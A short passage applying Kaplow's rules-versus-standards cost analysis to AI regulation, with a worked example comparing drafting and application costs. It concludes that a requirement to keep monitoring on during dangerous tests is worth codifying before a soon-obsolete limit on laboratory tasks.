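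Kaplow's approach also helps a regulator decide what to codify. Suppose the regulator can reuse much of the research from earlier decisions, so that a rule now takes 40 weeks to write instead of 100. Applying the rule takes 1 week per model, compared with an average of 4 under precedent. The rule saves work only if it lasts for at least 14 models. A limit on laboratory tasks that becomes obsolete after 12 models isn't worth writing. A requirement to keep monitoring switched on during dangerous tests might last for 50 models and save 110 weeks, so the regulator should codify that first.
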